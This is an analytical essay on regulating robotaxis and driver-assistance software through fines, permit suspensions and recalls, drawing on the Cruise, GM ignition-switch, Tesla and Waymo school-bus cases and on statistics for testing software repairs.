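Take an invented fleet of 3,000 cars that meets 6,000 stopped school buses a day and illegally passes one in every 1,000. That makes six violations a day, or 2,190 a year if every day is a school day. Police and bus cameras detect 20% of them, or 438. With a $300 fine, the company pays $131,400 a year. If the expected harm is $5,000 per violation, society loses $10.95 million. The company expects to pay $60 for each violation, which is about 1% of the harm. The matching fine is $5,000 divided by 0.2, or $25,000, and 438 of those come to $10.95 million. (A realistic school year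 would roughly halve the annual totals but leave the matching fine unchanged.)

The matching fine depends heavily on the detection rate. If more buses carried cameras and detection rose to 40%, it would fall to $12,500. Driving logs could in principle reveal every violation, in which case $5,000 would be enough. Compensation also reduces it. If the company already expects to pay injured people d per violation, the fine only has to cover the rest:

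F = (h − d) / q

If compensation, d, is $4,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine falls from $25,000 to $5,000. An official who ignores compensation would make the company pay twice for much of the same harm.

The formula would also set a $25,000 fine for a human driver who created the same risk with the same chance of detection. Few people could pay that, and human drivers, unlike software, already have reasons to stop, so there is a case for fining a developer more than a person for the same manoeuvre.

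### The developer's $2 million decision

Suppose that the developer can remove the fault now for $2 million, and that a planned rewrite of the software would remove it anyway in two years. Waiting would cause $21.9 million of harm, so society gains from the early repair. With a $300 fine, however, the repair would save the developer only $262,800 in fines. Georgia's maximum fine of $1,000 would raise that saving to only $876,000. The repair would save the developer money overall only if the fine exceeded about $2,280.

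Unlike a fine, a recall may only make the developer pay later for a repair it could have bought now. Suppose the $300 fine is in place and there is also a 50% chance that NHTSA will force a recall near the end of the two years. If the recall only requires the developer to install the $2 million fix, waiting costs $262,800 in fines plus an expected $1 million for the repair. The developer therefore does better to wait unless the chance of a recall is above 87%.

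A possible recall gives the developer a much stronger reason to make the repair early if it would also take the fleet off the road. If 3,000 cars stand idle for ten days and each loses $100 a day, the recall costs another $3 million. The expected cost of waiting rises to about $2.76 million, so the developer should make the repair immediately. The same is true whenever the chance of such a recall is above about 35%.

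| Penalty the developer expects | Expected cost of waiting two years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $300 fine | $262,800 | Wait |
| $1,000 fine | $876,000 | Wait |
| $25,000 fine | $21.9 million | Repair now |
| $300 fine and a 50% chance of a recall that requires only the repair | $1.26 million | Wait |
| $300 fine and a 50% chance of a recall that also idles the fleet for ten days | $2.76 million | Repair now |

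Waymo finished its school-bus update before it filed the recall, so the recall itself did not have to take any cars off the road. Remote updates make repairs quicker, but they also remove some of the cost that makes companies fear recalls. Carmakers, whose repairs usually require a visit to a workshop, have sometimes delayed recalls for years.

A regulator can order a recall without estimating the harm per violation or the detection rate, but a fine lets the company decline a repair that costs more than the harm it would prevent. If a fix cost $50 million and would prevent $21.9 million of harm, a developer facing $25,000 fines would rightly decline to make it, while a recall order would require it anyway.

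### Hiding, over-caution and shifting the blame

A large fine also makes hiding violations more profitable. If the developer could halve the detection rate to 10%, it would save $65,700 a year at $300 a violation and almost $5.5 million at $25,000. It might keep its logs for less time, interpret requests for data narrowly, or fail to forward the notices that California officers leave in its cars.

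The remedy Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) is to charge less for violations that the offender reports. In the example, the company could pay slightly under $5,000 for each violation it reported and $25,000 for each one the authorities found. With a 20% chance of detection, reporting would be slightly cheaper on average than staying silent, and the regulator would learn of all 2,190 violations instead of 438. If the company can lower the chance of detection by hiding evidence, the penalty for hiding it has to be much larger.

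Fines, like negligence claims, can also encourage over-caution. Suppose that stopping for a bus that isn't loading or unloading children costs the company $2 in lost time and costs other road users $8 in delay and the risk of a rear-end crash. With an expected fine of $5,000 per violation, the company would accept up to 2,500 needless stops to avoid one illegal pass. Those stops would cost the company and other road users $25,000 in total to prevent $5,000 of harm. If the company bore the full $10 cost of each stop, it would accept at most 500.

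The California State Assembly cites research finding that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the state's DMV from 2018 to 2022. Human drivers following the cars may have caused many of these collisions, but unexpected braking contributes too. California now collects reports of hard braking from fleets on testing permits, but doesn't require them from fleets in commercial service. It does require commercial fleets to report cars that get stuck in traffic and need a person to move them.

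A company can also avoid a penalty by making a person responsible. California's notice applies only while the autonomous technology is engaged, so a system that returned control just before a violation could leave its user with the ticket. Federal crash reporting rules address this by covering crashes in which the system was in use at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, and traffic enforcement could adopt a similar rule.

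A larger gap comes from the definition of an autonomous vehicle, which in the California DMV's regulation excludes driver-assistance systems that need a human to monitor them, even if they steer and brake. Two cars could illegally pass the same school bus while software was driving, and the company would receive a notice for one while the person supervising the other received an ordinary ticket. A developer could avoid notices by continuing to call its product an assistant. Ticketing the supervisor would be reasonable if that person could reliably prevent the error, but the Law Commissions doubted that people can.

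### San Francisco's parking tickets

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which someone pays for permission to do something, from a sanction, which they pay for doing something forbidden. San Francisco's parking tickets are legally sanctions, but for Waymo they seem to have worked more like prices.

Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, according to figures Gazetteer SF obtained from the city's transport agency. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. In 2024 Waymo received 589 tickets, with fines of $65,065. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) describes the citations as growing with the fleet. Dividing the tickets by the number of cars gives a rough check of this.

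| Period | Tickets | Approximate number of cars | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 300 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 800 | 5.2 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | 1,200 | 6.3 |

Tickets rose about sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, while the number of cars rose less than threefold. The 2024 fleet figure, from heise online's *Waymo*, covers only San Francisco, but the later ones cover the whole Bay Area, so tickets per car in the city probably rose more than the table shows.

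Tickets per car may have risen because each car made more stops, not because the cars parked worse. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone only in June 2024. If each car made about 2.7 times as many stops in 2025 as in 2024, the number of tickets per stop would have stayed the same. The number of pick-ups and drop-offs in the city would show whether it did. Waymo's number of tickets per car in 2024 was not unusual either. San Francisco issued 1.2 million tickets that year, or about 2.4 for each of its roughly 500,000 registered vehicles, although visitors received some of them.

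The fines were small for a company of Waymo's size, averaging $1,700 a day across the fleet, or about $2 per car. Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that it got most of its tickets after dropping off a passenger. The car will typically pull over in a restricted zone when the only other options are a busy road or a spot far from the destination. This choice involves weighing the parking rule against safety and convenience, and a fine of $2 a day is unlikely to change it.

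Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, blames the city instead. Herger argues that San Francisco has so little legal kerb space that taxis can hardly avoid stopping illegally unless they leave passengers too far from their destinations, and that the city makes money from the shortage. If so, a larger fine would mainly make passengers walk further or taxis stop more often in traffic lanes, and the city would do better to create more loading zones.

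The fines didn't stop Waymo's cars from parking illegally, though they may have deterred some of it, since nobody knows how the cars would have parked without them. That may be tolerable for parking. Stopping in an empty bus bay for half a minute barely affects anyone, and a company that pays a fine when it occasionally delays a bus is covering at least some of the harm. A fine that works only as a price would be much harder to defend for passing a stopped school bus, because no legislature intends to let anyone do that for a fee.

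### Cruise and the escalation to suspension

Until April 2026, the only formal action the California DMV could take against a company that broke its rules was to suspend or revoke its permit. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. In August 2023, after Cruise's robotaxis had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

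On 2 October, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in a crash. Cruise met officials the next day and played video of the crash. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials.

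On 24 October 2023, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California.

The financial penalties came later and were much smaller. In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved a $112,500 penalty. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise had failed to tell the authorities, not for the driving.

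General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the permit suspension was not the only cause. But the suspension did far more damage than the fines. For the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, one day off the road would cost $300,000, more than two years of $300 fines for passing school buses.

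Suspending a whole fleet also has a downside for the public. The safer fleet in the earlier example prevented 60 injury crashes a year, so replacing it with human drivers for a week would cause about one more injury crash. California's new restrictions let the DMV avoid much of that harm. For a school-bus fault, it could keep the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day and leave them running elsewhere. The case for suspending the whole permit is stronger when a company conceals evidence, because officials can't design a narrow restriction around a fault they don't know about.

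## Ordering a recall and testing the fix

Keeping robotaxis away from schools protects children while a fault lasts, but someone still has to fix it. In the United States, the main federal tool for that is the recall. Vincent (2021), a former chief counsel of NHTSA, explains why in *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety*. Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes and tires, but not the part of a driverless car that decides when to brake. NHTSA therefore usually can't object that a car's driving broke a federal standard. It has to find a safety defect or persuade the company to declare one.

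### From a complaint to a free repair

NHTSA's defect investigators work from owners' complaints, crash reports that companies must file, and the news. All three led the agency to open an investigation in October 2025, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It covers about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system that drives while a human supervises. NHTSA is investigating many separate suspected traffic offences, including running red lights, as one possible defect.

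Anyone can also petition NHTSA for an investigation. In September 2026 a petitioner sent the agency three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant the petition, which concerns about 1,000 cars.

An investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for information and decides whether to investigate further. Many investigations end there. In 2022, NHTSA began evaluating complaints about Teslas braking for no reason. It closed the evaluation, which covered 695,000 cars, in July 2026 because it had seen little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

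If the concern remains, investigators move to an engineering analysis, with more testing and closer study of crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers 3.2 million Teslas, reached this stage in March 2026. Investigators suspect that the software sometimes fails to detect poor visibility and so fails to warn the driver. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* reports nine incidents, with two injuries and one death. If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, the agency would convene a panel to decide whether to force a recall. Tesla could challenge a recall order in court, as General Motors did over its wheels, but manufacturers rarely let a dispute get that far.

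Once a manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to report it to NHTSA. The report identifies the vehicles, describes the defect and the repair, and gives a chronology of how the company reached its decision. The company then has 60 days to write to owners. In its 2022 letter *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla told each owner that it had decided that a safety defect existed in certain models and that their car was affected. The manufacturer must repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price, at no charge if the first buyer bought it within the past 15 years.

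Every quarter, the manufacturer reports how many vehicles it has repaired. If crashes or complaints continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works. The query may end without further action, or it may lead to a wider recall or a different repair.

### Repairing the cars before the recall

Under this procedure, the recall normally comes before the repair, because owners of a car with a bad wheel have to learn about the defect before they can take the car to a workshop. A company that can update its cars remotely may start the repair first. Tesla began sending a software fix for failing power steering to its 2023 Model 3 and Model Y in October 2023, but didn't declare a recall until February 2025, according to 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 because complaints had dropped markedly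 after the update.

When every car already has the repair, a recall mostly creates a public record. It is still worth insisting on, because owners learn what was wrong, injured people's lawyers can find the company's chronology, and NHTSA gets a formal remedy that it can test. NHTSA pressed Tesla on this in 2021, after the company updated Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, during an investigation without filing a recall. Teslarati reported that the agency asked Tesla either to file one or to give its "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so", and reminded the company that the law requires a recall once a manufacturer finds a safety defect.

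But the duty only applies to defects that create an unreasonable risk. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners summon their parked cars by phone. Electrek counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and six remote updates that NHTSA considered an adequate response. Nobody was hurt, and the incidents mostly caused minor damage at low speed, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA didn't require a recall for the nearly 2.6 million cars, which seems reasonable given how minor the damage was. However, a company could try to describe a more dangerous fault as minor and fix it quietly.

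Early repair also makes the investigation harder. Once the whole fleet has the new version, nobody can observe the old one on the road, so investigators need the developer to keep a working copy for replays. An update often contains unrelated changes as well. Unlike a stronger wheel fitted by a mechanic, a software repair can be altered by a later update, so NHTSA needs to know about later versions too.

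### What ordinary recalls achieve

Most research on recalls concerns workshop repairs, which many owners never get. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2011 that carmakers had been repairing about 65% of recalled vehicles on average. Remote updates have repaired a much larger share. Tesla had repaired 89.7% of the two million cars in its Autopilot recall by the first quarterly report and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In a recall for software that could miss an unlatched hood, Tesla had repaired 99.3% of 1.8 million cars by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

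These figures measure how many cars received a repair, not whether it worked. A perfect repair made to 65% of cars removes 65% of the danger. An update that reaches 98.8% of cars but prevents only half of the failures removes about 49%. Remote updates have largely solved the problem of getting repairs into cars, so regulators can now put more effort into checking that the repairs work.

In *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011) combined American accident records with recall data for each car model. They grouped drivers by model and followed the groups over time, because the records covered different drivers each year. They found that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. Models with a higher share of recalled cars repaired also had fewer accidents in later years.

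Nobody assigned the recalls at random, so some of the effect may have another cause. A driver who receives an alarming letter may drive more carefully, for example, and owners who repair their cars promptly may already be more careful people. The effect is small partly because most crashes result from how people drive, which a recall of brakes or airbags doesn't change. In a driverless car, a recall can change the driving itself, so a good repair could prevent a larger share of crashes.

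Recalls might also prevent defects in the first place if they cost companies enough. Economists have looked for this cost in share prices. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and subtract that from what happened when the news of a recall came out:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the return on the company's shares that day, Rₘ is the return on the whole market, and α and β describe the usual relationship between them. AR, the abnormal return, is the part of R that this relationship doesn't explain. If it is reliably negative, investors think the recall has made the company less valuable.

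Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars. They concluded that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, such as destroying bad drugs or repairing cars. Competitors' shares fell too. If that is right, shareholders' losses give companies a strong reason to avoid recalls, beyond the direct cost.

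Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalysed the car recalls but not the drug recalls. After addressing problems they saw in the data and method, they found little evidence of a significant loss to the recalling company or its competitors. This doesn't prove that car recalls cost shareholders nothing, because share prices are noisy. If a carmaker's shares move by about 2% on a typical day for unrelated reasons, averaging over 100 recalls still leaves a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The study could therefore easily miss an average loss of 0.3%, which is $150 million per recall for a company worth $50 billion.

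More recent work suggests that companies can reduce the penalty by choosing when to announce a recall. Mukherjee, Ball, Wowak and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, studied 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% came in clusters. The first recall in a cluster cost its company's shareholders up to 67% more than those that followed. A carmaker that has found a defect may therefore lose less by waiting for a competitor to announce first. Some of the clustering could have innocent causes, such as a supplier selling the same bad part to several companies, but investors' milder reaction to later recalls still gives companies an incentive to wait.

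These findings are weak support for relying on the stock market to keep companies careful. The loss may be small, and a company can reduce it by waiting, when a safety regulator wants it to act quickly. The five-day deadline doesn't prevent this, because it starts only when the company decides it has a defect.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 GM began to recall small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee bumped it or a heavy key ring pulled on it. This stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags, so they would not inflate if the car crashed. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. Some GM engineers had known for more than a decade that the switch turned too easily.

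Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, explained in 2014 why the company had taken so long to act. Engineers had classed the stalling as an inconvenience for customers rather than a safety problem, because they hadn't realised that it disabled the airbags. In 2005 they considered several repairs and rejected them, partly because of cost. The following year an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing its part number. When colleagues later tried to work out why the airbags failed in older cars but not newer ones, their records listed the switches as identical. An expert working for the family of a woman killed in a 2010 crash eventually discovered the difference by comparing the switches themselves.

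In a 2008 training presentation that NHTSA made public, GM also advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The advice suggests that using the word "defect" in a document had legal consequences.

If a company has to report a defect only once it knows about it, the rule can reward the company for not looking. Suppose an engineer could spend $100,000 on tests with a good chance of revealing a defect that would cost $100 million to repair. If the company runs the tests and finds the defect, it has five working days to report it, but if it never runs them, it can truthfully say it never determined that a defect existed. A federal court ruled in 1983, in another case against GM, that a manufacturer can't escape the duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion. That ruling helps, but the government still has to prove, often years later, what the company should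 have concluded from the information it had.

NHTSA had missed the problem as well. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating the airbags in two of the affected models, but the agency decided against it.

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million for reporting the defect late, the most the law then allowed and about $13 per recalled car. Federal prosecutors also charged GM with fraud and with concealing the defect from NHTSA. They said its staff had known of the danger by about the spring of 2012, some 20 months before the recall. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million in return for a deferral of the charges, which the prosecutors later dropped. A compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid out about $595 million. No GM employee faced criminal charges.

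The prosecution gave companies a strong reason to report what they know, but less reason to investigate, since GM would have been in a better position in 2015 if its staff had learned less in 2012. Congress has since raised the maximum civil penalty, but a larger fine for late reporting can also discourage companies from investigating. An authority can reduce this effect by requiring companies to report incidents whether or not they consider them defects, and by penalising a failure to investigate. Developers of driving software have less excuse for ignorance, because they have the logs and can replay an incident overnight. A regulator could treat an unexplained cluster of similar incidents as enough to start the reporting deadline, and ask for a written explanation whenever a company ships an update for a hazard without a recall.

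### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla gave some users of Full Self-Driving a feature that let the car roll through certain stop signs. Hill (2022) reports that the car could pass the sign at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it met seven conditions. American traffic law requires a full stop, though human drivers often don't make one.

Tesla met NHTSA about the rolling-stop feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on a recall on 20 January and filed its report on 27 January, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 cars, and the repair was an update that disabled the feature. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA (2022) nonetheless recorded the behaviour as a defect because failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of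 a crash.

Under the misconduct frame, police would have had to catch the cars one at a time and ticket the people supervising them, who hadn't written the feature. The recall dealt with all of the cars 17 days after the first meeting, but 15 months after the feature's release. A recall carries no fine of its own, so Tesla had to remove the rolling stop but paid nothing for having introduced it. If Tesla's staff knew the manoeuvre was illegal, an authority could have used both frames, with a recall to change the software and a penalty for the decision to ship it.

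Disabling the feature was easy because Tesla's programmers had written it as a separate function with explicit conditions. A policy trained on recordings of human drivers could learn the same behaviour without anyone programming it, and engineers would then have no function to switch off. They would have to retrain the policy or add a rule that overrides it, then test whether the change worked.

### The Autopilot recall

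Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must pay constant attention. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, according to the chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, and later moved to an engineering analysis. Its investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in foreseeable ways. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

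Tesla filed a recall for about two million cars on 12 December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes it made. Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, to reduce confusion about whether it was steering. The software monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week. On two models, Tesla made the warning text larger and moved it higher on the screen.

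In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because of 20 crashes in cars that already had the repair. In the agency's own tests with the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in updated cars, and a driver could switch it off again even while driving. Tesla had already altered the extra monitoring and released separate updates to reduce crashes in wet conditions and in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both kinds of crash before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left these updates out of it.

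Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had offered "the least possible remedy" to find out how little NHTSA would accept, and that other carmakers would follow unless the agency responded forcefully. A company that chooses its own remedy has an incentive to choose a cheap one. But the 20 crashes don't prove that this remedy failed. Tesla had repaired about 1.8 million cars by the first quarterly report, so even a repair that halved the crash rate would have left some crashes.

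NHTSA therefore asked for Autopilot mileage, week by week, with and without the repair installed. From this it can calculate

R = (x₁/M₁) / (x₀/M₀)

where x₁ is the number of crashes over M₁ miles with the repair, and x₀ is the number over M₀ miles without it. If R is 0.5, the repaired cars crash half as often. With only 20 crashes after the repair, the margin of error is wide. Chance alone makes a true average anywhere from about 12 to 31 compatible with that count. The comparison also has other weaknesses, since Tesla's separate updates were reaching the same cars, and roads and weather change with the season.

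NHTSA also asked Tesla what crash reduction it had predicted for each change and how it had calculated the figure. It is sensible to ask any developer for this before it ships a repair, because a prediction made in advance gives everyone something to test. The agency does not appear to have closed the query, more than two and a half years after opening it, although the quarterly reports show the recall as almost complete.

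### Testing a repair to a learned policy

Tesla mostly changed Autopilot's warnings and settings, which NHTSA's engineers could check one by one. Retraining a driving policy can create new faults elsewhere, so testers have to look for those as well as confirm that the original fault is gone.

Testers need fresh cases to check the fix. Engineers will retrain the policy on the recorded incident, and the retrained car will then probably handle that incident correctly, but perhaps only because it has learned to respond to that street and that bus. A better test uses situations the developer didn't train on, from other streets and in other weather, including some that an outside tester has kept secret. If the developer sees the results and retrains, the testers should replace those cases, because the developer is now effectively training on them.

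Testing many repairs can produce a misleading pass even if none of them was trained on the test. Suppose each bad repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 such repairs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and be submitted. The regulator should therefore ask how many versions failed before the submitted one passed.

To look for new faults, engineers run the old and new policies through the same broad set of situations and compare the results case by case. In a hypothetical test of 100,000 situations, the old policy fails in 80 and the new one in 45. The lower total could still include 25 new failures, if the new policy corrected 60 of the old ones. Engineers should examine those 25 individually, because failing to see a cyclist is more serious than braking sharply on an empty road. The set also has to include situations with no obvious connection to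 the repair, since a change can cause faults elsewhere. Waymo, for example, attributed its school-bus fault to a change in how its software predicted other road users.

A developer can next run the new policy in the background of cars that still use the old one. The new policy calculates what it would do, and engineers look for cases where the two policies disagree, with no risk to the public. This can't show how other drivers would have reacted, because the car never carries out the new policy's choices, so at some point the developer has to let the new policy drive.

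Releasing the new driving policy to a few cars at first limits the damage if all copies share a new error, but a small release is slow to find rare errors. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars meets 6,000 stopped school buses a day, and the new policy illegally passes one in 2,000. In a trial release, 30 cars would meet 60 buses a day and make one illegal pass every 33 days on average. With 300 cars, the average would be one every three days or so.

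A slow release also leaves cars with the old fault on the road. If the old policy passes one bus in 1,000, the cars still running it would commit nearly six violations a day during the trial. A developer can avoid this trade-off by temporarily keeping those cars away from school buses, or by adding a simple rule that holds the car still while the stop arm is out. If the developer chooses at random which cars get the new policy first, it can also compare them fairly with the rest.

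Someone has to keep counting failures and encounters after the full release, and decide beforehand what failure rate will trigger a return to the previous version. A fall in complaints was fairly good evidence that Tesla's steering repair had worked, because drivers notice when the steering becomes heavy. It would be poor evidence that a robotaxi's behaviour around school buses had been fixed, since the car may be empty and a child is unlikely to report an incident to NHTSA if the car didn't hit them.

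### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose that a repaired system meets n school buses and passes none of them illegally. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

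p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. It takes about 47,000 encounters if there is one failure, and about 63,000 if there are two.

The fleet of 3,000 cars would meet 30,000 stopped buses in five school days. The smaller fleet in the earlier design-defect example, which meets 20,000 a year, would need 18 months to meet that many, so it would make sense to test it mostly in simulation or on a closed track with a real bus.

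The test is hard on good repairs too. The table gives the chance that a system gets through 30,000 encounters without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A system twice as safe as the standard requires would fail the test more than three times out of four. A regulator who wants to avoid rejecting good repairs should run a longer test that allows a few failures, and decide before it starts how long it will be and how many failures to allow.

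The rule of three also depends on every trial providing new information, which copies of one policy often don't. Suppose a developer reaches 30,000 by replaying 300 situations 100 times each. If the policy always responds to a given situation in the same way, the other 99 replays add nothing. The developer has run 300 trials, and can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 100. When replays of the same situation are partly correlated, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

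n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where m is the number of replays of each situation and r is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and r = 0.5, the 30,000 replays are worth about 594 independent trials, which brings the limit to about one in 200. A test without any failures gives no way to estimate r, so the cautious choice is to count each distinct situation once.

Using a sample that leaves out the difficult situations can do even more damage. Let w be the share of real encounters that belong to a type the test never included, such as buses that a car approaches from a side street. The car might fail in all of those, so the highest overall rate that the evidence can't rule out is

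w + (1 − w)(3/n)

If w is 1%, the limit stays just above one in 100 even after a billion clean trials of the other types. Testers can lower it only by finding the missing situations and adding them to the trials. They know some from the original incident and other companies' reports, but new ones will appear when a city buys different buses or the fleet expands to another state.

Software updates raise a similar difficulty. The 30,000 clean encounters are evidence about the version that drove them, and a developer that updates its policy every few weeks may never accumulate that many on one version. Restarting the count after each small change would be excessive, because most of the behaviour will be the same. But the developer should have to show that the behaviour is mostly unchanged before it counts earlier encounters towards the new version. It can do this by running both versions through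 the same school-bus encounters and explaining every difference.

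## One robotaxi fleet under citations and recalls, 2025 to 2026

Between August 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxi fleet drew traffic citations, several federal recalls and a restriction on the company's California permits. Within a few months, officials treated the same behaviour both as a product defect and as misconduct, which makes this the closest available test of the two frames on one driving system.

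### The first repair at school buses

Cameras on Austin's school buses film vehicles that pass an extended stop arm, and the school district can issue a $300 ticket each time. By late November 2025, the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the school year began in August. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If Waymo had been fined for all 25, at $300 each in Austin and $1,000 each in Atlanta, it would have owed $11,700.

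NHTSA opened its defect investigation on 17 October, 25 days after the event in Atlanta. That month, Waymo's engineers looked into why its cars were passing more stopped buses and traced the rise to the August software release. NHTSA's recall report does not date this discovery exactly, so the federal investigation may or may not have prompted it. On 30 October, a safety committee at Waymo decided to send a correction immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, the last of them 56 days after the first event that Waymo linked to the fault.

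That first event also took place on 22 September, but the recall report doesn't identify the city. The report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, whereas the car in Atlanta had stopped. Waymo detected the event through its monitoring, and no one issued a citation for it.

Citations gave officials dated evidence of what the cars had done, and the defect investigation led to an explanation of why. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, but the two school districts counted 25 violations. Some of the other 13 may never have led to a citation, and others may have had a different cause. Any violation from August, for example, would have happened before Waymo widely installed the faulty release in mid-September. Waymo's recall covered one way the software could make a car pass a bus illegally, whereas a citation covers any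 illegal pass, so a company can repair exactly what its recall describes and still receive citations.

### Violations after the update

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, took up the request in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). She cited the district's 19 incidents, so the district's tickets became evidence in the federal investigation. She asked whether Waymo had stopped or would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall.

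Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced the recall on 5 December and said its recent fixes had improved safety enough. According to Waymo's chronology, its safety board had decided on the recall three days earlier, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses. NHTSA's email may have influenced that decision, but it can't have caused the repair, because Waymo had finished it a week before the email was sent.

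By then there was some evidence that the repair was incomplete. At least five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, and the district reported another on 1 December. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, since Waymo took 12 days to install it across the fleet, but the violation on 1 December came two weeks after the last installation.

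Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the Austin school district's count of violations at 20 in early January. The NTSB describes two more incidents, on 12 and 14 January, bringing the total to at least 22. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route. Austin recorded about 1.4 violations per school week up to late November, and at least 0.6 per school week from then until mid-January. The later rate is based on only three known incidents, and chance would produce an apparent improvement this large about one time in eight if the true rate had not changed.

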